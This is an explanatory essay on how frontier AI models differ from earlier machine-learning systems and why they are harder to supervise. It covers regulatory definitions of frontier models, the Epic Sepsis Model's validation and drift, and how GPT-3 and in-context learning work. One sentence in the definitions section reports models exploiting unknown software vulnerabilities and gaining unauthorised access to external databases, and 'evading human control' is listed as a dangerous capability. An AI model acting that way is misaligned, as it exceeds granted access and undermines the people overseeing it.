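# How frontier AI models differ from earlier machine-learning systems, and why they are harder to supervise

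## Frontier models, earlier systems and supervision: the basic terms

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which take an instruction in ordinary language and produce text, computer code or, increasingly, actions in other software. Most earlier machine-learning systems had a narrower purpose. A team picked one task, such as flagging fraudulent card payments, gathered data for it, and tested the system on that task before anyone relied on it. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a science paper that drew on expert interviews in 2023, similarly describes AI systems up to then as able to do one thing or a few closely related things.

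The difference matters for supervision, the ways people and institutions check, limit and correct what a system does. Frontier models have a reputation for being hard to supervise, and a common explanation is that they learn on their own and act too fast for people to follow. This section defines the terms needed to test that explanation.

### Weights, tokens and context

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input into output. Training sets the weights. Developers first have the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) remark in *Frontier AI Regulation* that this simple exercise produces a broad range of abilities. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs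 that earn a higher reward more likely.

Using a model is a separate process from training it. When someone types a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Its context is everything available to it at a given moment, including the instructions, the conversation, any documents and the results of earlier steps. None of this changes the weights, even when the model picks up a new task from examples in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. The UK government paper notes that longer inputs, or a link to an up-to-date databank, can partly serve as a memory. This may look like learning to a user, but it disappears when the context is cleared.

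### The model and the system around it

A model's weights do nothing by themselves, so people use a model through a system, which is the software that passes text to the model, selects what goes into the context, stores notes between sessions and carries out tool calls. A tool call is a structured request by the model that makes other software act, for instance to run a search or send a payment. The system's operator sets its permissions, which determine the files, accounts and tools the model can reach.

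The same model weights can run in a chat window that returns only text or in a program that can issue refunds from a company's bank account. A test of the model alone would give both the same score, although a mistake can do far more harm in the second setting. For this reason, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the boundary of the frontier as shifting with tools, permissions and operating environments as well as with technical progress. It counts agents as frontier AI in their own right. In practice, an agent is usually a model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again.

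Developers and customers also tend to know about different parts of the system. A developer may have studied the model's weights for months but have little idea what permissions a customer has granted it. The customer knows those permissions but often cannot inspect the weights.

### What counts as "frontier"

The term "frontier model" has no settled definition. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, group the main definitions by whether they rely on relative capability, capability plus risk, or training compute. They also report the criticism that the term is hype and draws attention away from existing harms toward hypothetical ones. That criticism is about priorities, so someone who accepts it could still need to know which models a rule covers.

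Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu, defined frontier AI by relative capability in the voluntary safety commitments they made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which covers very capable "general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day.

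This wording keeps up with the field without yearly rewriting, and the words "or systems" bring in the software around the model. It excludes specialised models, however capable, whereas the World Internet Conference includes them. It is also hard to apply because, taken literally, it requires a model to equal the best there is, yet it gives no tests or date for the comparison. *Our mission*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a definition that an outsider could check. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A recent model can therefore qualify without being the best, and the Forum intends the definition to be that broad.

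Under any relative definition, a model stops counting as a frontier model once better rivals have been around for long enough, even though it can still do as much harm as on the day of its release. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's frontier AI law of September 2025. The legislature warned in the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation.

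Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Foundation models are broadly trained models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. In 2023 they thought that no deployed model had yet shown such capabilities, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), by lead author Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others, reports that models have since exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

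Narrow models also fall outside this definition, even dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that found more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for them. They would leave such models to more targeted rules. The larger difficulty is that a regulator would have to establish that a model is dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition is too imprecise for regulation, and they suggest starting with models trained with a very large amount of computing.

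Lawmakers have mostly settled on that proxy. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, an operation being roughly one addition or multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A bill before the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, has the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The European Union's threshold is a tenth as high. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities.

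A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and outsiders may be able to verify the figure. But compute is a proxy for risk, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers at a single point.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As training runs grow, it covers more and more models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute, so capable models can fall below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several of these ways, including better algorithms and distillation, in which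 a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

The biggest omission from training thresholds is the computing a model uses when it answers. A model often gives better answers when it can write out more steps or make several attempts, which uses more computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on this computing. It argues that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 when the model can make repeated attempts and reason for longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the computing used for initial training as its example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use have both become more important. SB 53 addresses the first of these, since its count includes reinforcement learning. California's Department of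 Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

These definitions rank models by ability, danger or the scale of their training. None of them measures how hard a model is to supervise, and a model could meet all of them and still be easy to check in a particular job.

### The properties at issue

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an essay on extinction risk, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) attribute the concern about AI to a combination of properties: work across many domains, rapid communication, the use of external tools, long sequences of action and wide deployment. They add that none of these is enough for a catastrophe on its own. Similar properties are relevant to supervision, a more ordinary matter than extinction, and it helps to define each one so that evidence could show that a system lacks it.

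The range of tasks is the simplest term to define. A model counts as doing many tasks if one fixed set of weights can perform tasks its developers never separately trained it to do, given only an instruction. Researchers can test this by giving the model a varied list of tasks, without changing its weights, and comparing its results with those of purpose-built systems.

A model uses context when instructions, examples or documents change what it does while its weights stay the same. If a model answers the same question many times with a document and many times without it, a consistent difference between the two sets of answers shows the document's effect.

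Reasoning is a more contested term. Experts whom the UK government consulted in 2023 disagreed over whether models reasoned abstractly or matched patterns from their training data. A narrower definition avoids this dispute by counting a model as reasoning if it answers correctly more often when it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. This definition leaves open whether the written steps reveal how the model reached its answer, which is probably the more important question for a supervisor who hopes to learn something by reading them.

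Ordinary software has called other programs for decades, in an order that a programmer wrote down. A model chooses its tools when it decides which tool to use, what input to give it and when to stop. Logs from several runs will show whether the sequence of tool calls changes with what the model finds.

"Autonomous learning", one of the supposed obstacles to supervision, can mean different things. Strictly, it means that the weights change during use without any decision by the developer, which can be checked by comparing the weights before and after. People also use the phrase for a system that stores notes and behaves differently next week with the same weights, or for a model that its developer has retrained and released again. A supervisor can read or delete stored notes, but must repeat the tests for a new version. The UK government paper listed some ability to self-improve after deployment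 among the things that future systems would need, and did not attribute it to the models of 2023.

How much a system's speed hinders supervision depends on how quickly people can react. The relevant measure is the harm that builds up before someone notices and stops the system. A program that sends a thousand wrong letters a minute does little damage if a cap stops it after ten letters, while a slow program can do a great deal of damage if nobody checks its results for a year.

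### Who supervises, and with what evidence

Supervision is different from "supervised learning", a training method in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as scans that doctors have marked as healthy or diseased. A model trained this way can still run without supervision.

Some supervisors work more closely with a model than others. The closest are users who check its outputs, such as a doctor who compares a summary with the patient's notes or a programmer who runs the code. Users see one case at a time and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when their own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

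An institution, such as a hospital, a bank or the developer, validates the system by testing, before and during use, whether it performs as intended for a stated purpose, and by watching for drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs when the world no longer matches the training data. An institution can measure an error rate that no single user would notice, but only for the purposes it thought to test, and the possible purposes of a general-purpose model are open-ended.

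A public authority examines the institution by reading records, demanding evidence and, where the law allows, imposing penalties. It may never see an individual output. California's SB 53 gives the state this kind of role. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Ziosi and her co-authors describe a "trust but verify" division of labour, in which companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims.

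The World Internet Conference reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such arrangements, an authority depends on what the institution it supervises chooses to hand over, much as that institution depends on its users to report what went wrong.

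### Differences of degree

Much of this applied to machine learning well before frontier models. The UK government paper acknowledges that even the people who build frontier models cannot fully explain how they work inside, but large neural networks built for a single task could be opaque too. Trading algorithms acted faster than any person could follow, and Sienicki and Sienicki list financial algorithms that can amplify instability among the familiar failures of technology. Companies that recommend videos or products have long retrained their models continually on fresh data. Even reusing what a model learns on one task for another goes back to research in the 1980s and 1990s.

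To show that frontier models are harder to supervise, we need evidence that a check that worked on an earlier system stops working on a frontier model, and an explanation of which property is responsible. Showing only that a frontier model is opaque, fast or frequently changed proves little.

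## The Epic Sepsis Model: an earlier system with one task

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop sepsis. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, built a sepsis warning score into its product. By 2021 the score had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

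The Epic Sepsis Model is a good baseline because it has almost none of the properties that people say make frontier models hard to supervise. It does one task, writes no text, calls no tools and, in its first version, did not change with use. Researchers were also able to measure how poorly it performed at some hospitals.

### From past patients to an alert

Epic trained the model by supervised learning on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The inputs were facts from each patient's record, such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medications. Each encounter also had a label, which was 1 if the patient had sepsis and 0 if not.

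Epic's first version turned the inputs into a probability with a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated probability of sepsis, the x's are the patient's inputs, and the b's are coefficients, which are this model's weights. The sum z can be any number, and the first part of the formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a coefficient of 0.7 on a yes-or-no input roughly doubles the estimated odds of sepsis when the answer is yes.

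Training means choosing the coefficients that make the following quantity as small as possible:

−Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ × (size of the coefficients)

The sum runs over all past patients, and yᵢ is the label of patient i. The sum grows when the model gives a low probability to someone who had sepsis or a high one to someone who did not. The last term makes this a *penalised* regression. "Size" usually means the sum of the coefficients' absolute values or of their squares, and λ sets the weight of this term. With many inputs, a model can easily fit coincidences in its training data, and the penalty keeps a coefficient small unless a larger one improves the fit enough to outweigh it.

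The model's coefficients did not change after training, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes them as static. The software recalculates each patient's score about every 15 minutes on a scale from 0 to 100 and sends an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, as Kamran and colleagues report. After an alert, a nurse or doctor has to look at the patient and decide whether to act.

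### The Michigan test

Wong and colleagues tested the score on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Michigan was not one of the three health systems that had supplied the training data, so this was an external validation. The researchers counted a patient as having developed sepsis if the records met federal surveillance criteria or contained diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs, and then compared these results with the scores. They left out hospitalisations eligible for live alerts, so doctors treated the patients in the sample without the model's advice.

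Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 6.6%. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis had a 63% chance of receiving a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic's internal documents had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, but ward staff are alerted only to those whose scores cross a threshold. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. At a threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

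Even with a specificity of 83%, the model produces many false alarms because most patients do not have sepsis. Out of 1,000 admissions like Michigan's, about 66 involve sepsis. The model flags 22 of these and misses 44. It also flags about 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis. Staff therefore have 181 flagged patients to look at, and 22 of them (12%) have sepsis.

Doctors also catch many sepsis cases without the model, so not all of the 22 are a gain. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. That is 7% of all sepsis cases, or about 5 per 1,000 admissions. Staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment was late.

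Kamran and colleagues later looked into why the model added so little. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, each time counting fewer of the scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
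| Only those before the first sign that staff were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than chance, probably because its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, which raises the score, so the model predicts what the doctor already suspects. Part of the fall in AUC occurs because less information is available early in a hospital stay. To account for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, but only from 0.60 to 0.51.

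### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use, and that they had picked a low threshold. A threshold of 6 might suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses.

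This is partly right, because raising the threshold does reduce false alarms. Amy Carpenter Aquino, in the magazine *CAP Today*, cites an Epic report in which 16% of flagged patients had sepsis at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. But a higher threshold also misses more patients with sepsis, and at Michigan the model was already missing two-thirds of them. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's own range, and the hospital used it for its alerts. More importantly, the AUC does not depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76.

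Epic also claimed the 183 patients as a success, since in real use the model would likely have identified people "who otherwise might have been missed". The two sides agree on the number but disagree about whether finding those patients justifies the extra checks. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, so a hospital with staff to spare might reasonably accept 38 checks to find one patient whose treatment would otherwise be late. But that assumes the alerts speed up treatment, and Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found patients did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model.

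The most substantive disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but he considered billing codes too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. A supervised model learns to predict its labels, so if the labels are billing codes, it learns to predict billing codes.

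### The alerts of April 2020

The best-known example of drift, which medical researchers often call dataset shift, comes from the same hospital. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how Michigan deactivated the model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The paper attributes these to the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed the mix of patients and therefore the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many patients now had a fever because of a virus. In the formula, the patients' x's had changed, but the b's still suited patients from 2013 to 2015.

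Other evidence makes the diagnosis less certain. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped early in the pandemic at 24 hospitals in four health systems, even though cancelled operations meant fewer patients. But *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the study behind that account, treats drift as only one possible explanation. Patients in the first wave were very ill, and more than a quarter of those in hospital needed intensive care or died. Even accurate alerts can be a nuisance when staff have no time to respond. The study also cites earlier work in which the model ranked patients with and without Covid-19 about equally well. The model's ranking, which was already weak, may therefore have been no worse than before, while far more patients crossed an alert threshold set for normal conditions.

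The hospital could act without knowing which explanation was right. Nurses reported too many alerts, and a committee that oversaw clinical AI had the power to turn them off. It paused the alerts between three and four weeks after the hospital's first Covid-19 admission. Clinicians could carry on treating patients in the meantime because they had never depended on the alerts to do so.

Most drift is less conspicuous. Finlayson and colleagues list ordinary causes such as a more sensitive blood test, a new set of diagnostic codes, a software update that redefines a variable, or a merger that brings in rural patients. Payment rules can matter too. Recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose when hospitals' reimbursement for it changed. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured slow drift by taking a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients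 from 2008 to 2010, and applying it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, the old model missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A nurse would probably not notice one extra missed case in 100 patients, which is why Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to monitor accuracy routinely as well as listen to their staff.

### What Epic changed

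Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the single regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Epic also stopped defining sepsis by billing codes and adopted Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals can now train the model on their own past patients before they use it.

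Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The old version kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

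The old version scored 0.84 at its best site, slightly above what Epic had originally claimed, so Michigan's 0.63 does not represent every hospital, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. An earlier study, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

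The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. The results may also somewhat overstate the model's performance. The alerts were live, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count as suspected infection under Sepsis-3. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria within their first hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

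Even a good AUC depends on whether it is calculated per patient or per score. In a preprint on the second version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis, which is the usual method, and 0.62 when they judged every score separately. The second figure is arguably closer to the experience of a doctor deciding whether to believe a score at a particular moment.

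### Why the failure was measurable, and why it took so long

Researchers could establish all this because the model had one task, and patients' records showed within days or weeks whether they had developed sepsis. Experts disagree about how to define sepsis, but anyone who prefers a different definition can relabel the same hospitalisations and recalculate the results. The model's output was a single number, so it was clear what the model had predicted. Its coefficients were fixed, so a result based on patients from 2018 still applied to the model that hospitals were running in 2021.

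It also mattered that a person decided on treatment after an alert. Hospitals could calculate scores without showing them to anyone, and researchers could then compare them with the doctors' own decisions to check whether the scores would have given the doctors new information. However, staff may ignore alerts that are usually wrong or, through automation bias, trust them too much.

Opacity was less of an obstacle to testing than Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) had feared. Their editorial, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, published alongside the Michigan study, warned that more complex tools might put up "insurmountable barriers" to testing by individual hospitals. Four health systems have since tested the more complex second version with much the same measures as the first. Local training seems to merit more concern, because each hospital now has a slightly different model, and a good result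 at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another.

The model was still poorly supervised. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before the Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. It did not have to pass a review by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, and no formal system tracked its performance across hospitals, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. US banks, by contrast, already had supervisory guidance on validating their models. Epic said that customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures. That helps hospitals that have the staff to check them, but outsiders have to rely on those customers to do the checking.

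The second version was also widely used before it was independently tested across several health systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it for live predictions, and the first such test came out in February 2026. The old version stayed in use even after a bad result was published. Michigan, which had paused it in 2020, went back to it at some later point and used it for live alerts until installing the replacement in late 2024. More than 100 organisations still had the original in August 2025.

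## GPT-3: one model for many tasks

The Epic Sepsis Model turned a patient's record into a single number. GPT-3, a language model that the US company OpenAI described in May 2020, turns any text into more text, so the user chooses the task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) had it translate, answer quiz questions, add numbers and correct grammar, all with the same weights. Later models are far more capable, but people still use them the way GPT-3 made familiar, by describing the task in the context.

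Before GPT-3, developers usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it, which means training a general model further on labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues wrote that this typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. It also produced separate weights for each task, which developers could test on that task alone.

### Training by prediction

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Training sets them by reducing a quantity called the loss:

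L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The training text has T tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gives that token after reading the ones before it. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", then "Paris" adds 0.69 to the sum when the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when the model gives it 0.01. After each batch of text, the training program changes the weights slightly to lower the loss.

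The sepsis model's loss worked in the same way but needed a label for every patient. In ordinary text, the next token is the label, so OpenAI could train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some books and Wikipedia.

Web text contains translations, quizzes with answers and worked sums. Being able to add helps a model predict the number after an equals sign, which helps explain why such simple training produces so many skills. But the loss does not measure truth, and Brown and colleagues point out that it weights every token equally, regardless of importance.

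### Attention

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. Its central operation, attention, lets earlier tokens change how the model represents the current one:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the model uses its weights to calculate three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query, to stop the results from growing too large. The softmax step then raises e to the power of each result and divides by the total, which gives shares that add up to 1. The output is an average of the values, weighted by these shares.

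This example uses the phrase "the river bank", with d = 4 and made-up numbers. The query for "bank" is (1, 1, 0, 2), and each value has two entries, one for water and one for money.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

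The output for "bank" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0.5, 0.5), or about (0.79, 0.12), which leans towards water. In the phrase "the savings bank", if "savings" has the same key but the value (0, 1), the output is (0.12, 0.79), which leans towards money. The context changes the output, although the model's weights stay the same. In a real model the lists are much longer, and their entries rarely have such clear meanings.

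GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 heads that do this calculation in parallel with different weights. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's numbers into a probability for every possible next token. An instruction at the top of the context can steer an answer much further down because the model can still use the instruction's keys and values when it processes later tokens.

### Examples in place of a dataset

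Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the context contained an instruction and no examples. The one-shot setting added one worked example, and the few-shot setting added as many as would fit. That was usually between 10 and 100, since the context could hold only 2,048 tokens. The following is a complete few-shot prompt in the format they used for translation, with invented sentences and three examples where they used 64:

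```
The library is closed today. = La bibliothèque est fermée aujourd'hui.
I have lost my keys. = J'ai perdu mes clés.
Where is the station? = Où est la gare ?
The bread is still warm. =
```

GPT-3 translates by continuing the text it is given. Vaswani and colleagues had trained their English-to-French model on 36 million sentence pairs, and that model could only translate English into French.

The comparison somewhat overstates what the prompt contributed, because 64 examples are not enough to teach a model French. GPT-3 must have learned French from its training data, in which about 7% of the words were in languages other than English. It also translated less well, scoring 32.6 on a standard set of news articles from 2014, compared with the 41.8 that Vaswani and colleagues had reported. Both scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

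| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), % correct | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| English to French, BLEU | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards, % correct | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

The TriviaQA result is impressive because the earlier system had been fine-tuned for such questions and could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its weights and the prompt. In LAMBADA, the examples mainly convey the format. The missing word always ends the sentence, but without examples nothing in the prompt indicates this, so a language model may continue the passage in some other sensible way. Several fill-in-the-blank examples show that the answer should be one word. A single example was apparently too few,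 since GPT-3 did worse with one than with none.

GPT-3 could not reverse a word, even when given 100 examples. Its tokens are often whole words or large parts of words, which makes working on single letters awkward, but it removed stray symbols from between the letters of a word 67% of the time. It also failed to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, scoring 49.4% when guessing would give 50%. Rephrasing the prompt did not help. BERT-Large, a much smaller model, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning.

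That task is part of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for BERT-Large fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. So in 2020, anyone with a single task and enough labelled data was usually still better off with a specialised model.

### What the examples do

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training. They suspected that this varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but it also used invented words in sensible sentences after reading a definition, and it had almost certainly not seen those words before.

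Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for a mechanism inside the network. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the context. Suppose a text mentions "Professor Adeyemi" and later reaches the word "Professor" again. A head in an earlier layer has already recorded, in the numbers for "Adeyemi", that "Professor" came just before it. The induction head's query matches this record, and the head makes "Adeyemi" more likely as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the model need not have memorised the phrase. A looser version that matches similar tokens could continue more abstract patterns, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation.

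Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Induction heads appeared during a short early phase, just when the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. A change to the architecture that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when this improvement occurred. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later disabled induction heads in somewhat larger models as they predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion performed much worse than before, while disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. Natural language probably requires more than induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for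 In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, ask what the model is calculating, whatever the mechanism. To predict the next sentence of a biography, it helps to work out that the text is a biography. They call such a hidden property a concept, and suggest that a model treats a prompt in the same way:

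p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. One of the paper's prompts states Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and stops after "Marie Curie was". If "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation" start out equally probable, and each example is ten times as likely under the nationality concept, then after two examples the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of nationality, and "Polish" becomes the obvious continuation. This would explain why a few examples can be enough for the model to identify the task.

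Xie and colleagues prove that the model settles on the correct concept as examples accumulate, provided the examples separate the concepts clearly enough to outweigh the oddity of the prompt. The prompt is odd because few biographies jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. The proof assumes that a simple random process generated the training text and that the model has learned that process perfectly. Neither assumption holds for real text and models. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence on both sides, including a finding that language models break a rule that Bayesian learners must obey in such settings. The rule is roughly that a learner's predictions should not drift in a foreseeable direction without new information. The Bayesian account may still be a fair approximation, and it is compatible with induction heads, which could be part of how a network carries out the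 calculation.

If examples mainly identify a task, their answers might not need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by replacing the answers in prompts with random ones. They used 26 datasets and six models, including GPT-3, each with two ways of extracting a prediction. Performance dropped by at most about five percentage points in nearly every case. Other changes lowered performance more. Scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points when the example inputs came from unrelated text, and models that had to produce the answer directly lost 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the possible answers. One model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every answer was wrong, which suggests some models did use the answers.

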